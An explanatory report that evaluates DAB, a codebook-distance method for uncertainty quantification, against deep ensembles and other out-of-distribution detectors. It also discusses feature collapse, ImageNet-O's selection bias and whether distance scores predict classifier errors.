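All the known evidence on DAB's performance comes from the paper that introduced it, *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*. Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained DAB on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and compared it with deep ensembles and other methods that need only one pass through one network. DAB was better than the ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images, but on CIFAR-10 it was worse than them at detecting its own mistakes.

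### The main results

The CIFAR-10 models were tested on two sets of unfamiliar images, SVHN (house numbers, far OOD) and CIFAR-100 (everyday objects and animals, near OOD). The ImageNet models were tested on ImageNet-O, which contains photographs chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers. The table gives each method's AUROC and the share of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image that it puts in the wrong order (one minus the AUROC).

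| Task | DAB | Ensemble | Wrong pairs, DAB | Wrong pairs, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.986 | 0.970 | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.922 | 0.916 | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrong against right answers on CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.951 | 7.0% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet against ImageNet-O | 0.743 | 0.642 | 25.7% | 35.8% |

DAB's score of 0.922 means that if one CIFAR-10 test image and one CIFAR-100 test image are picked at random, there is a 7.8% chance that DAB places the familiar CIFAR-10 image farther from the codebook than the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 image. The ensemble of five networks ranks about 8.4% of these pairs wrongly, so DAB makes about 7% fewer errors. On house numbers, DAB makes less than half as many errors as the ensemble.

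We can roughly estimate how many unfamiliar images each alarm would miss from its AUROC if we assume that familiar and unfamiliar scores follow bell curves of the same width. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the codebook distance's AUROC of 0.922 corresponds to missing about 36% of the CIFAR-100 images, and the ensemble's 0.916 to missing about 38%. On house numbers, the figures would be 7% and 16%. Real distances can't be negative and are probably skewed, so the true figures may be quite different. Still, either alarm would probably miss near-OOD images fairly often.

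On house numbers, DAB's AUROC of 0.986 is higher than any that the DDU and DUE papers reported for four other single-pass methods, DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU. Even if DAB only matched the ensemble, it would be the better choice for a system that has to answer quickly, because it runs one network instead of five.

In the third row of the table, DAB does worse than the ensemble at predicting misclassification on CIFAR-10, putting 43% more pairs in the wrong order. This contradicts the statement in Apostolopoulou and colleagues' abstract that DAB predicts misclassification better than earlier methods, including ensembles. The comparison is imperfect because each method is scored on predicting its own classifier's mistakes, and the two classifiers make different ones. This makes the size of the gap less certain, but it doesn't suggest that DAB is ahead.

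### ImageNet

On ImageNet-O, DAB's lead over the ensemble is about 0.10, by far the largest in the table. The result is modest in absolute terms, since DAB puts about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Under the bell-curve assumption, an alarm that accepts 95% of familiar images would miss about 76% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 87% for the ensemble. DAB also lost some classification accuracy.

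The ImageNet figures for OOD detection and misclassification prediction come from separately trained and tuned models, so a single DAB model may not match both. For example, the compression strength *β* that works best for one task may be mediocre for the other. The ensemble's members have no such setting, and an engineer can use the same ensemble for both tasks.

If researchers tune an OOD detector on the same unfamiliar images they later test it on, the results will overstate how well it detects new ones. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their benchmark by setting aside other unfamiliar images for tuning. For CIFAR-10, they use 1,000 images from 20 classes that don't appear in the test.

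### How much of the gain comes from the codebook?

DAB differs from an ordinary classifier in both its training and its score, so a high AUROC could come from either. In their most informative ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see how much it matters, Apostolopoulou and colleagues kept the trained DAB network and replaced the codebook distance with confidence scores. The distance did better, which is good evidence that it contains information about unfamiliarity that the class probabilities lack.

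The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the confidence scores came from a single random sample of each encoding. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs encodes an aeroplane as N(0, 1), and for a sample *z* the decoder's dog logit exceeds its cat logit by 2*z*. If *z* is 1.5, the gap is 3 and the decoder gives dog a 95% probability. Averaged over many samples, the probability would be about 50%. The codebook distance has an exact formula and no sampling noise, so part of its advantage may come from the noise in the confidence scores. Averaging the decoder's predictions over, say, 100 samples would remove most of that noise and make the comparison fairer.

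The remaining ablations vary the number of codes *k*, the dimension of the encoding, and the constants *α* and *β*. They can show how much the results depend on careful tuning, but they don't isolate the codebook's effect, because all four settings also influence the encoder during training, and a better encoder would help almost any distance score. Even when comparing one code with several, a lower AUROC for the single code could come from worse encodings rather than a cruder summary of them, because training pulls all the encodings towards one Gaussian, which may separate the classes less well.

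A cleaner test would compare several distances computed from the same trained DAB encoder, such as the codebook distance, the Mahalanobis distance to the class centres and the distance to the 50th nearest training example. If all three did equally well, DAB's contribution would be its training method, and the codebook would mainly save storage. If the codebook distance did best, the soft assignments or the comparison of variances would be part of the reason. The other two distances would not reflect an unusual variance if they were computed only from the means.

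### Few unfamiliar datasets and missing baselines

SVHN and CIFAR-100 are only two of the many kinds of image that a CIFAR-10 classifier might be given. Zhang and colleagues test such classifiers on six datasets, two similar to CIFAR-10 and four less similar. They find no method is consistently best, and the ranking can change a lot between datasets.

House numbers may be a particularly easy test for a method like DAB. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score detected most house numbers but missed most photographs of places. DAB's distance includes a Mahalanobis term, so DAB could well have the same weakness, and its result on house numbers can't rule that out.

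DAB's main results table also lacks a Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour or energy baseline, though all three were standard by 2024 and work with an already trained network. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results give some idea of their strength. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the datasets in each group, from three training runs of a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network. LogitNorm, in the last row, changes the training loss so that the network can't become more confident just by making all its logits larger.

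| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| LogitNorm | 0.923 | 0.967 |

DAB's 0.922 on CIFAR-100 is higher than the near OOD average for nearest neighbours and almost the same as the average for LogitNorm. The networks and the mix of datasets differ, so these averages aren't directly comparable with DAB's score. Still, given these scores, DAB probably wouldn't have a clear lead on near OOD images if someone tested all the methods on the same network.

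Random variation in training probably can't explain the 0.006 margin over the ensemble on CIFAR-100. Paplhám and colleagues trained several uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 three times each, and the standard deviation of the near OOD results was only 0.001 for their deep ensemble, 0.001 for DDU and 0.002 for SNGP.

The AUROC of a five-network ensemble on house numbers varies by 0.010 across the DDU, DUE and DAB papers, presumably because of details such as how the networks were trained and how their five predictions were turned into a score. DAB is ahead of all three ensembles on house numbers, but if ensembles vary as much on CIFAR-100, a slightly better one would erase DAB's lead there.

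### How ImageNet-O handicaps softmax confidence

The largest margin in DAB's favour is on ImageNet-O, a dataset of images selected for high softmax confidence. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, started with the full ImageNet collection and removed everything belonging to the standard thousand classes. They ran the remaining photographs through a ResNet-50 and kept those that it assigned to one of the thousand classes with high confidence. Then they picked 2,000 visually clear images by hand. The dataset includes pictures of T. rex, for example, which looks similar to triceratops, one of the thousand classes.

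Selecting images this way penalises the score used for selection, even if that score is as good as its rivals. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of 1,000 unfamiliar images, and their misses are independent. The first detector misses 200 images. On a test set of only those 200, it catches none, while the second catches about 160.

On ImageNet-O, softmax confidence from the ResNet-50 did slightly worse than random scores would. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which for random scores equals the share of unfamiliar images in the test. That share was 2,000 out of 12,000, or 16.7%, and the ResNet-50 reached 16.2%. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, compared 525 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-O and found that the ResNet-50 did worst, and they call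 the dataset "strongly biased".

The handicap carries over to networks that had no part in the selection. A DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored 16.1%, and a much deeper ResNet-152 scored only 18.0%. If the first network mistakes a T. rex for a triceratops because the two look alike, other networks will often do the same, and averaging their predictions in an ensemble doesn't remove a mistake they all share. An ensemble that relies on softmax confidence therefore starts ImageNet-O at a disadvantage, and the disadvantage is greatest if its members are ResNet-50s.

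DAB's result still has some value, because DAB built its encodings from the features of a ResNet-50 and so also had to work with a network that these images tend to fool. Switching to another score doesn't always help. Hendrycks and colleagues tried the maximum logit on more than ten networks and found it slightly worse than softmax confidence. A network with an extra output trained to estimate its own confidence did worse still, at 14.3%. Mukhoti and colleagues did get an improvement by fitting a density to the features. The features probably retain some evidence of unfamiliarity that the logits lose, and DAB probably uses it. But we can't tell from ImageNet-O how much of DAB's 0.10 lead would remain on unfamiliar images that nobody had selected for high confidence.

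Galil and colleagues' benchmark would be one way to test DAB on the unfamiliar classes that are hardest for it. They average a classifier's confidence over 150 images from each unfamiliar class, sort the classes by this average, and form groups of a thousand classes at 11 levels of difficulty. They then test the classifier on 50 other images from each class. This way, no classifier is tested on a set built around another's weaknesses. For DAB, the hardest classes would be those closest to its codebook. All 525 classifiers they tested fell to nearly chance level on their hardest groups, and DAB might too.

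Some supposedly unfamiliar photographs contain familiar objects. *In or Out?* (2023) found such photographs in popular test sets for ImageNet, including one of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A classifier that is confident because it recognises the oranges is correct, but the test counts this as an error. Removing such pictures reduced the share of unfamiliar images that detectors accepted, in some cases by more than half. Selecting pictures for high confidence could make the problem worse, because those with a familiar object are more likely to pass. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to prevent this by having graduate students memorise the classes and check the images by hand.

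Higher scores on ImageNet-O are now possible. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports a best AUROC of 0.958, from a Mahalanobis score on features divided by their length. That result used a much stronger network with extensive pre-training, so it is weak evidence about whether DAB's score is better or worse than a Mahalanobis score. Most of the strong networks in the study had also trained on the full ImageNet collection, the source of ImageNet-O's images. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against this because it makes the test trivial.

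### Later tests

As of December 2026, there is no known independent replication of DAB's results or later comparison that includes it. Several studies from 2026 could reasonably have included such a comparison. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on ImageNet, ten of them based on features, but all 21 work on already trained classifiers, whereas DAB has to train an encoder and a codebook. Paplhám and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results over repeated training runs for DDU, SNGP and deep ensembles, but not for DAB. The review by Gillis and Trappenberg discusses DUQ, DDU, DUE and SNGP as deterministic uncertainty methods but does not include DAB among them.

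The lack of a replication matters more because similar methods have not always done well when other researchers tested them. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compared seven methods on brain signals recorded while people imagined moving. Two similar methods, DDU and DUQ, did worse than all the others, including plain softmax confidence.

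## Why can an unfamiliar input land close to the codebook?

Codebook distance depends on an image's encoding, so if an encoder gives an aeroplane nearly the same encoding as a dog, the aeroplane will be close to the codebook however different the two photographs look. Researchers call this feature collapse. It can happen in a classifier that works well on familiar images, and changing the threshold or the number of codes cannot undo it.

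### What training leaves out

A toy encoder shows one way in which collapse happens. Suppose it receives two numbers for each image, the length *a* of whatever sticks out at the front and the width *b* of whatever sticks out at the sides. It outputs a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean

*m* = *ua* + *vb* − 2

where training sets the weights *u* and *v*. All the cats and dogs in the training data have *b* = 0, so *v* has no effect on the training loss. Many networks also train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, and this pulls *v* to zero. If *u* ends up at 1, typical cats with *a* near 0 have encodings around −2, and typical dogs with *a* near 4 have encodings around 2. These are the positions of the two codes in the earlier DAB example.

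A familiar dog with a snout of 3.8 has an encoding at 1.8 and a score of 0.025. An aeroplane with a nose of 3.9 and wings of 10 has an encoding at 1.9 and a score of about 0.009. The aeroplane is therefore scored as more familiar than the dog, and any threshold that flags the aeroplane also flags the dog. DAB's comparison of variances would help only if the encoder gave the aeroplane an unusual variance, and training does not ensure this.

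Collapse can also remove differences that would be easy to learn. Li and colleagues trained a network on only three of CIFAR-10's classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified about 95% of new images correctly. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. To recognise cats, the network only had to distinguish them from vehicles, and features like fur and legs, which dogs share, are enough for that. If the training data had included dogs as a fourth class, training would have pushed the network to learn how they differ from cats.

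### Forcing the encoder to preserve distances

One remedy is to require that different inputs get different features. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, write this as a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which has to hold for any two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂:

*c*₁ ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖ ≤ ‖*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ *c*₂ ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖

Here *f* is the encoder, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. The lower bound rules out collapse. In the toy example, the dog and the aeroplane are 10 apart as inputs but only 0.1 apart as encodings. With *c*₁ = 0.5, their encodings would have to be at least 5 apart.

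DUQ uses a gradient penalty to encourage this. The gradient measures how fast a network's output *g* changes as the input changes, and the penalty pushes its length towards 1:

*λ* (‖∇ₓ *g*(*x*)‖ − 1)²

The constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A gradient of length 1 doesn't mean that the output responds to every change. The toy encoder's mean has the gradient (1, 0), which has length 1, so the penalty is zero even though wings have no effect on it. The penalty is also slow to compute. In Postels and colleagues' timings on CIFAR-10, DUQ took about three times as long to train as an ordinary softmax network.

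SNGP, DUE and DDU use spectral normalization, which takes less computation. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. This puts an upper bound on how much the layer can stretch distances, and in a residual network it also leads to a lower bound. A residual layer adds its input *x* to a computed term *g*(*x*), so its output is *x* + *g*(*x*). If *g* can stretch distances by at most a factor *c* below 1, it can cancel at most a fraction *c* of the difference between two inputs, so at least a fraction 1 − *c* remains.

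This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With *c* = 0.9, one layer preserves at least a tenth of any distance, but ten layers are guaranteed to preserve only a ten-billionth. The encoder in Sun and colleagues' experiments also reduced each CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features. No continuous function can do this without giving some different inputs the same output, so the lower bound can't hold for all possible images, though it might still hold for those that matter in practice.

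Postels and colleagues tested whether a stronger constraint gives a better score. They trained DUQ, DDU, SNGP and a fourth method, MIR, on handwritten digits at various regularization strengths. MIR replaces the distance constraint with a decoder trained to rebuild the input from the features, so that the features retain more of the image. They tested the methods on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees and measured how well each method's uncertainty ranked wrong answers above right ones. The table gives the rank correlation between regularization strength and this measure. A value of 1 means stronger regularization always gave a better ranking.

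| Method | What it does to prevent collapse | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | −0.83 |
| DDU | Spectral normalization | −0.43 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | 0.61 |
| MIR | Reconstruction of the input | 0.96 |

Only MIR improved clearly as the constraint grew stronger. The networks were small and the data simple, but Postels and colleagues report similar results for pictures of clothing and for detecting unfamiliar images. They suspect the problem comes from measuring distance between images pixel by pixel. That seems plausible, since such a constraint pushes the encoder to preserve a slight shift of a dog within a photograph as well as real differences in content.

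Their tests on CIFAR-10 also give little reason to rely on spectral normalization. DDU detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.663, compared with 0.979 in the paper that introduced it, so the constraint didn't ensure good features when another group tested it. MIR reached 0.916 and SNGP 0.925, which suggests that retaining more of the image isn't always better than constraining distances. The best result, 0.992, came from DCU, which first trains the encoder to tell individual images apart. This took a lot of computation and also made the classifier more accurate, so the gain may come partly from the longer training.

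### Does an information bottleneck prevent collapse?

Apostolopoulou and colleagues argue that DAB's information bottleneck prevents feature collapse. This is surprising at first, because the bottleneck penalises information about the input, while MIR improved by retaining more of that information.

The best argument for the bottleneck is that it makes familiar encodings compact. If the encodings of dogs are spread between 0 and 4, an unfamiliar image at 1 is among them. If compression packs those encodings between 1.8 and 2.2, the image at 1 lies outside the group and far from a codebook fitted to it. Sun and colleagues' results fit this account, since their nearest-neighbour score missed far fewer unfamiliar images after contrastive training packed each class together.

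But DAB's loss doesn't keep unfamiliar images out of the compact groups, because it is computed only on training images. Compression can also remove features that would have distinguished unfamiliar images. Suppose half of the cats and half of the dogs in the training data have smooth coats. An encoding that records whether the coat is smooth contains an extra bit of information about the image, or 0.69 nats, which can add as much as 0.69*β* to the loss without improving classification. The encoder can lower its loss by dropping smoothness, even though an aeroplane's unusual smoothness would have helped show that it was unfamiliar. The bottleneck neither encourages nor discourages recording wings, because they never occur in the training data.

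So a bottleneck can reduce collapse or cause it, depending on whether the benefit of compactness outweighs the loss of features. DAB's good results on house numbers and CIFAR-100 show that compression didn't cause severe collapse on those datasets, but an encoder without a bottleneck might have done as well, so they don't establish that the bottleneck prevented collapse. A more direct test would be to train DAB with several values of *β* and measure each time how well a classifier trained on labelled examples can separate the encodings of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

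### What the features still contain

For each of four ordinary ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones using the network's features. They trained it on labelled examples of both and tested it on new images from the same sources. They call it an oracle because a real detector has no labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will face. On the harder unfamiliar datasets, even the oracle couldn't clearly separate the two groups. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error, one minus its AUROC, as irreducible for any score based on the same features.

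A codebook distance can in principle outperform the linear oracle, because the distance isn't linear. For example, if familiar encodings lie at −2 and 2 and unfamiliar ones at 0, a linear classifier has an AUROC of 0.5, while the distance to the codes separates the groups perfectly. But a linear classifier has much more freedom with hundreds of features than with one. In a larger comparison on twelve models, the best of six existing scores was consistently worse than the oracle, so the oracle is probably a fair estimate of what is achievable.

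In that comparison, larger models and more pre-training reduced the oracle's error, but slowly. The largest model was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pre-trained on a vast collection of images from the internet. Even with this model's features, the oracle had an error of over 5% when Li and colleagues compared ImageNet with ImageNet-OOD. The best existing score did much worse than the oracle, so a detector can do badly even when the features contain the evidence it needs.

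Much of this gap comes from irrelevant directions in the feature space. Suppose an unfamiliar image differs from familiar ones by three standard deviations in one direction and is ordinary in every other. If the encoding has only that direction, squared Mahalanobis distance detects such images with an AUROC of about 0.97. With 500 independent directions, a familiar image has an average squared distance of 500. The unusual direction adds an average of 9, but chance variation in the other 499 mostly hides this increase, and the AUROC falls to about 0.58. With eight directions it would be about 0.88, which favors small encodings like DAB's, provided that the unusual direction is one of the eight.

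To measure this effect, Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on familiar and unfamiliar features together. They then computed the Mahalanobis score on the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

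This method requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be, and directions that work for one kind of input often don't work for another. The 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of its images but made the same network considerably worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist's plants and animals.

### A better summary can be a worse detector

A model that describes the training data more accurately can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, so improving a codebook's fit to that data may not help it detect them. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class in the features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the fitted covariances with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. As they did this, the model described familiar data less and less well, but its detection of unfamiliar images improved at every step.

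Their one-dimensional example shows why this is possible. Familiar inputs follow N(0, 1), unfamiliar ones follow N(2, 1), and the density model is N(*μ*, 1). The model fits the familiar data best when *μ* = 0. Its score then grows with distance from 0 in both directions, so familiar inputs near −2 score as high as unfamiliar ones near 2, and the AUROC is about 0.86. If *μ* is a large negative number, the model fits the familiar data very badly, but its score increases from left to right across the data. Because the unfamiliar inputs lie mostly to the right of the familiar ones, the AUROC rises to 0.92. If they lay to the left, the same model would do much worse than chance.

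The ideal density ratio compares how likely an input is under familiar data with how likely it is under unfamiliar data. A codebook represents only the familiar data, so an engineer can't choose the number of codes just by checking how well the codebook fits held-out training data.

Researchers disagree about how much of this problem comes from poor density estimates. Generative models, which learn the distribution of whole images, sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes this to errors in the models' density estimates. Better estimates would remove that kind of failure, but not the one in the example above, where the exact density of the familiar inputs still gives a worse ranking than a badly wrong density does.

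### Missing familiar features or new ones?

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that logit-based detectors succeed mainly because unfamiliar objects activate fewer of the features that the network learned for its known classes, not because the network detects anything new. In one of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained on six of the ten classes, images from those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images from the other four classes activated about six.

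To check that the missing features belonged to the objects, not the background, the researchers trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as birds, boats and dogs, and tested it on seven others, such as cats and buses. They blurred the object in each familiar image and recorded which features changed. Then they took the unfamiliar image with the lowest maximum logit and compared each feature's contribution to that logit with its usual contribution on familiar images. Weaker activation of features that normally indicate the object lowered the logit by 6.2. The other kinds of object-related features together lowered it by only 1.3. Across all 857 unfamiliar images, the features that normally indicate the object accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

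Unfamiliar images in these experiments tended to gather near the centre of the feature space, while training had pulled the known classes outwards. In the two-code example, the centre is at 0, where the score is 2.0, so the codebook would flag images there. But an unfamiliar object that activates the familiar features won't be near the centre. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which new categories that closely resemble known ones tend to be confused with them at high confidence.

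Dietterich and Guyer drew three predictions from their hypothesis and found support for all of them:

- **The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis score.** The logit uses only the features that matter for a class, while the Mahalanobis score uses all of them. When the researchers held out four CIFAR-10 classes as unfamiliar, the AUROCs were 0.883 and 0.597.
- **Hiding a familiar object should make it look unfamiliar.** Blurring the familiar objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54.
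- **Training on extra classes should help.** For a classifier with ten CIFAR-100 classes, adding 80 others during training raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.757 to 0.886.

The Mahalanobis result is weaker support than the other two because irrelevant directions would also explain it. It still counts against distance scores, since the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.588 even on the richer features the network learned from the extra classes. Lee and colleagues got much better results with that score on house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10, so the difficulty may be mostly with unfamiliar classes that resemble the known ones.

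Dietterich and Guyer also point out that a familiar object can hide an unfamiliar one in the same image. If a dog sits next to a strange machine, the dog activates the usual features and the logit for "dog" stays high. A codebook has the same problem if the image's encoding stays close to a dog code. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding each object in the image and then scoring it separately, which works only if the object finder also responds to objects it wasn't trained on.

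### Using the features that the classifier discards

If the familiarity hypothesis is right, a detector might improve by also looking for new features. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, argue that some information about these features reaches the feature layer but is lost when the final layer computes the logits. Suppose the final layer's weights for "dog" are 1 and 0.01. A dog with features (4, 0) has a dog logit of 4, and an aeroplane with features (4, 10) has a dog logit of 4.1. The second feature distinguishes the two, but its weight is so small that it barely changes the logit.

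Their score uses each feature both before and after multiplication by the weight. It joins the two lists into one vector and takes the cosine of the angle between this vector and the average vector for the predicted class. It then rescales the cosine to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a normalized logit. They tested the score on NINCO, a set of photographs selected to contain no ImageNet objects, using a measure that rewards both rejecting unfamiliar images and classifying familiar ones correctly. With a large transformer called Hiera-H, the score reached 0.812 on this measure, compared with 0.784 for the best earlier method and 0.706 for the maximum logit.

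Most of the gain doesn't depend on combining the two lists, since a version with only the original features reached 0.809. This is some evidence that codebooks could work, since they also compare features directly. But neither method can recover a difference that the encoder removed before the feature layer.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, go back to the image itself. They use a B-cos network, a design whose whole calculation for a given input *x* reduces to a single set of weights *θ*(*x*). Training aligns these weights with the parts of the input that the network uses. Their novelty score is

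1 − cos(angle between *θ*(*x*) and *x*)

which is large when much of the input plays no part in the calculation. They add this to an ordinary distance from the two nearest training examples. In one test, rockets were the only familiar class. Aeroplanes had features close to those of rockets, and the novelty score helped to separate them.

The improvement is modest. The AUROCs they report for eight datasets average 0.946 (they state 0.953), compared with 0.939 for the best earlier method. They also report about 40% fewer errors of one type on three datasets, but call these errors false negatives in one place and false positives in another. They chose the threshold for that comparison using the correct answers, so an alarm in real use might not achieve the same reduction.

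### The invisible gorilla effect

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors for image classifiers were better at flagging an unfamiliar mark if its colour resembled that of the object the classifier had learned to examine. The title refers to a psychology experiment with a similar result, in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

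Their main experiment trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using about 25,000 photographs without rulers, ink or colour charts. The unfamiliar images showed lesions with ink marks or colour charts, which the researchers had sorted by colour. Lesions are reddish, so red ink resembles them more than black, green or purple ink does. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. Missing the other colours could let more classification errors go unnoticed, because the classifier's accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on images with black ink and 20 points lower on those with purple ink.

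The researchers ran 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks, with 25 training runs each. On the two sets of real skin images, methods based on hidden features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the mark's colour differed from the lesion's, while methods based on confidence lost 1.5. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC fell from about 0.86 to 0.70 on ink marks. On photographs of metal nuts, it fell from 0.71 to 0.37, which is worse than chance, though only 16 of those photographs had ink.

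Real marks of different colours might also differ in size or position, so the researchers recoloured the charts digitally. The effect remained for most methods. An experiment on chest X-rays gives even better evidence. Hearts look bright in these images, and with a network trained to recognise enlarged hearts, bright squares pasted into the image were easier to detect than dark ones. The Mahalanobis AUROC fell by about 6% from the brightest squares to the darkest. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect, and the AUROC fell by about 4% from the darkest squares to the brightest. The squares were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the network had learned.

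Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour differences tend to lie along directions in which familiar features already vary a lot. A Mahalanobis score gives these directions little weight. In their skin classifier, directions with more variance tended to be more sensitive to the colour of the ink, with a rank correlation of 0.47. This correlation is moderate, so variance is probably only part of the explanation. DAB was not among the 40 methods, but its codes also have covariances, and a code with high variance in some direction gives little weight to shifts along it.

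Randomly varying the colours of the training images narrowed the gap for some methods and widened it for others, and strong variation reduced accuracy on familiar images by 5.5 percentage points. Removing the five most colour-sensitive components from the features worked better. The researchers used colour charts to identify these components, and removing them also reduced the gap for ink marks. To do the same for a codebook, an engineer would need examples of unfamiliar marks in several colours and would have to refit the codes to the remaining features.

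## Does a large distance mean that the prediction is wrong?

Suppose an encoder avoids feature collapse, so that every unfamiliar input lies far from the codebook. The distance would then separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly, but it would not show which predictions are wrong. The table sorts 1,000 invented inputs to the cat-dog classifier by whether the input is familiar and whether the prediction is correct.

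| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 800 (a tabby, "cat") | 50 (a small terrier, "cat") |
| Unfamiliar input | 100 (a cartoon of a dog, "dog") | 50 (an aeroplane, "dog") |

A perfect shift detector flags the 150 inputs in the bottom row. It catches only half of the 100 errors, because the rest are on familiar inputs, and it also flags 100 correct predictions. Its AUROC is 1 for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones but only about 0.69 for telling wrong predictions from right ones. A perfect error detector flags the right-hand column and has an AUROC of about 0.64 as a shift detector.

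If every unfamiliar input belonged to a new class, every flagged input would be misclassified, but the shift detector would still miss the 50 mistakes on familiar inputs.

### Mistakes on familiar inputs

In the earlier example with two codes, typical cats have encodings near −2 and typical dogs near 2. A terrier that looks a lot like a cat might be encoded at −1.8. The decoder would classify it as a cat, and its distance of 0.025 would be as small as that of many real cats. Other misclassified inputs are encoded between the codes and have larger distances, so distance contains some information about errors.

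*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested how well distance identifies wrong predictions on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The classifier got 708 of 10,000 images wrong, most often by confusing cats with dogs. The paper used a simple distance from an image's features to the centre of its predicted class, with each feature scaled by its usual spread. This distance ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for MSP. The 5,000 predictions with the smallest distances included 48 errors, while the 5,000 with the highest MSP included 8. These figures come from a single training run, and a better distance measure might do better. DAB's codebook distance reached 0.930 on its own classifier's errors, though the ensemble did better.

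*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) found a similar result for medical images. It compared nine confidence scores on six datasets, and no advanced method consistently beat plain softmax confidence. It concluded that a method that is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs isn't necessarily better at detecting errors on familiar ones.

### Corrupted images and simulated driving

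One might expect distance to predict errors better under covariate shift, since classifiers make more mistakes as images become less like the training data. Postels and colleagues tested this for several deterministic uncertainty methods. They trained classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which contains images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity.

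They also tested the methods on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. Cityscapes-C applied the same corruptions to photographs of city streets. For CARLA-C, the researchers trained the networks on midday scenes from a driving simulator, then lowered the sun in small steps until it was below the horizon and added rain in four steps.

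Postels and colleagues measured what this report calls ranking, although they call it calibration. Most of the methods don't output probabilities, so they used the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones. They pooled the results from all levels of severity, including clean images. This should help a distance score, because both distance and the error rate tend to rise with severity.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
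|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

(Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times, switching off a random part of it each time, and compares the outputs.)

DDU, which scores an input by the density of its features, did worse than softmax entropy on all three tests. On simulated driving it did worse than chance, meaning that a correctly labelled pixel was slightly more likely than a wrongly labelled one to have the higher uncertainty. DDU's network segmented the clean images almost as well as the others, so a poor classifier doesn't explain the result. SNGP, which gets its uncertainty from a Gaussian-process output layer, gave much steadier results. On CARLA-C, SNGP was at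 best level with softmax entropy (0.853 against 0.854), although the paper states that SNGP consistently beat it.

Postels and colleagues attribute this to information in the features that is unrelated to whether the prediction is right. At dusk, for example, a road's features may move far from those of any road at midday, yet the network may still label the road correctly. A density score penalises the whole change. SNGP's uncertainty comes from its class predictions, so it gives less weight to a change that leaves the predicted class clear.

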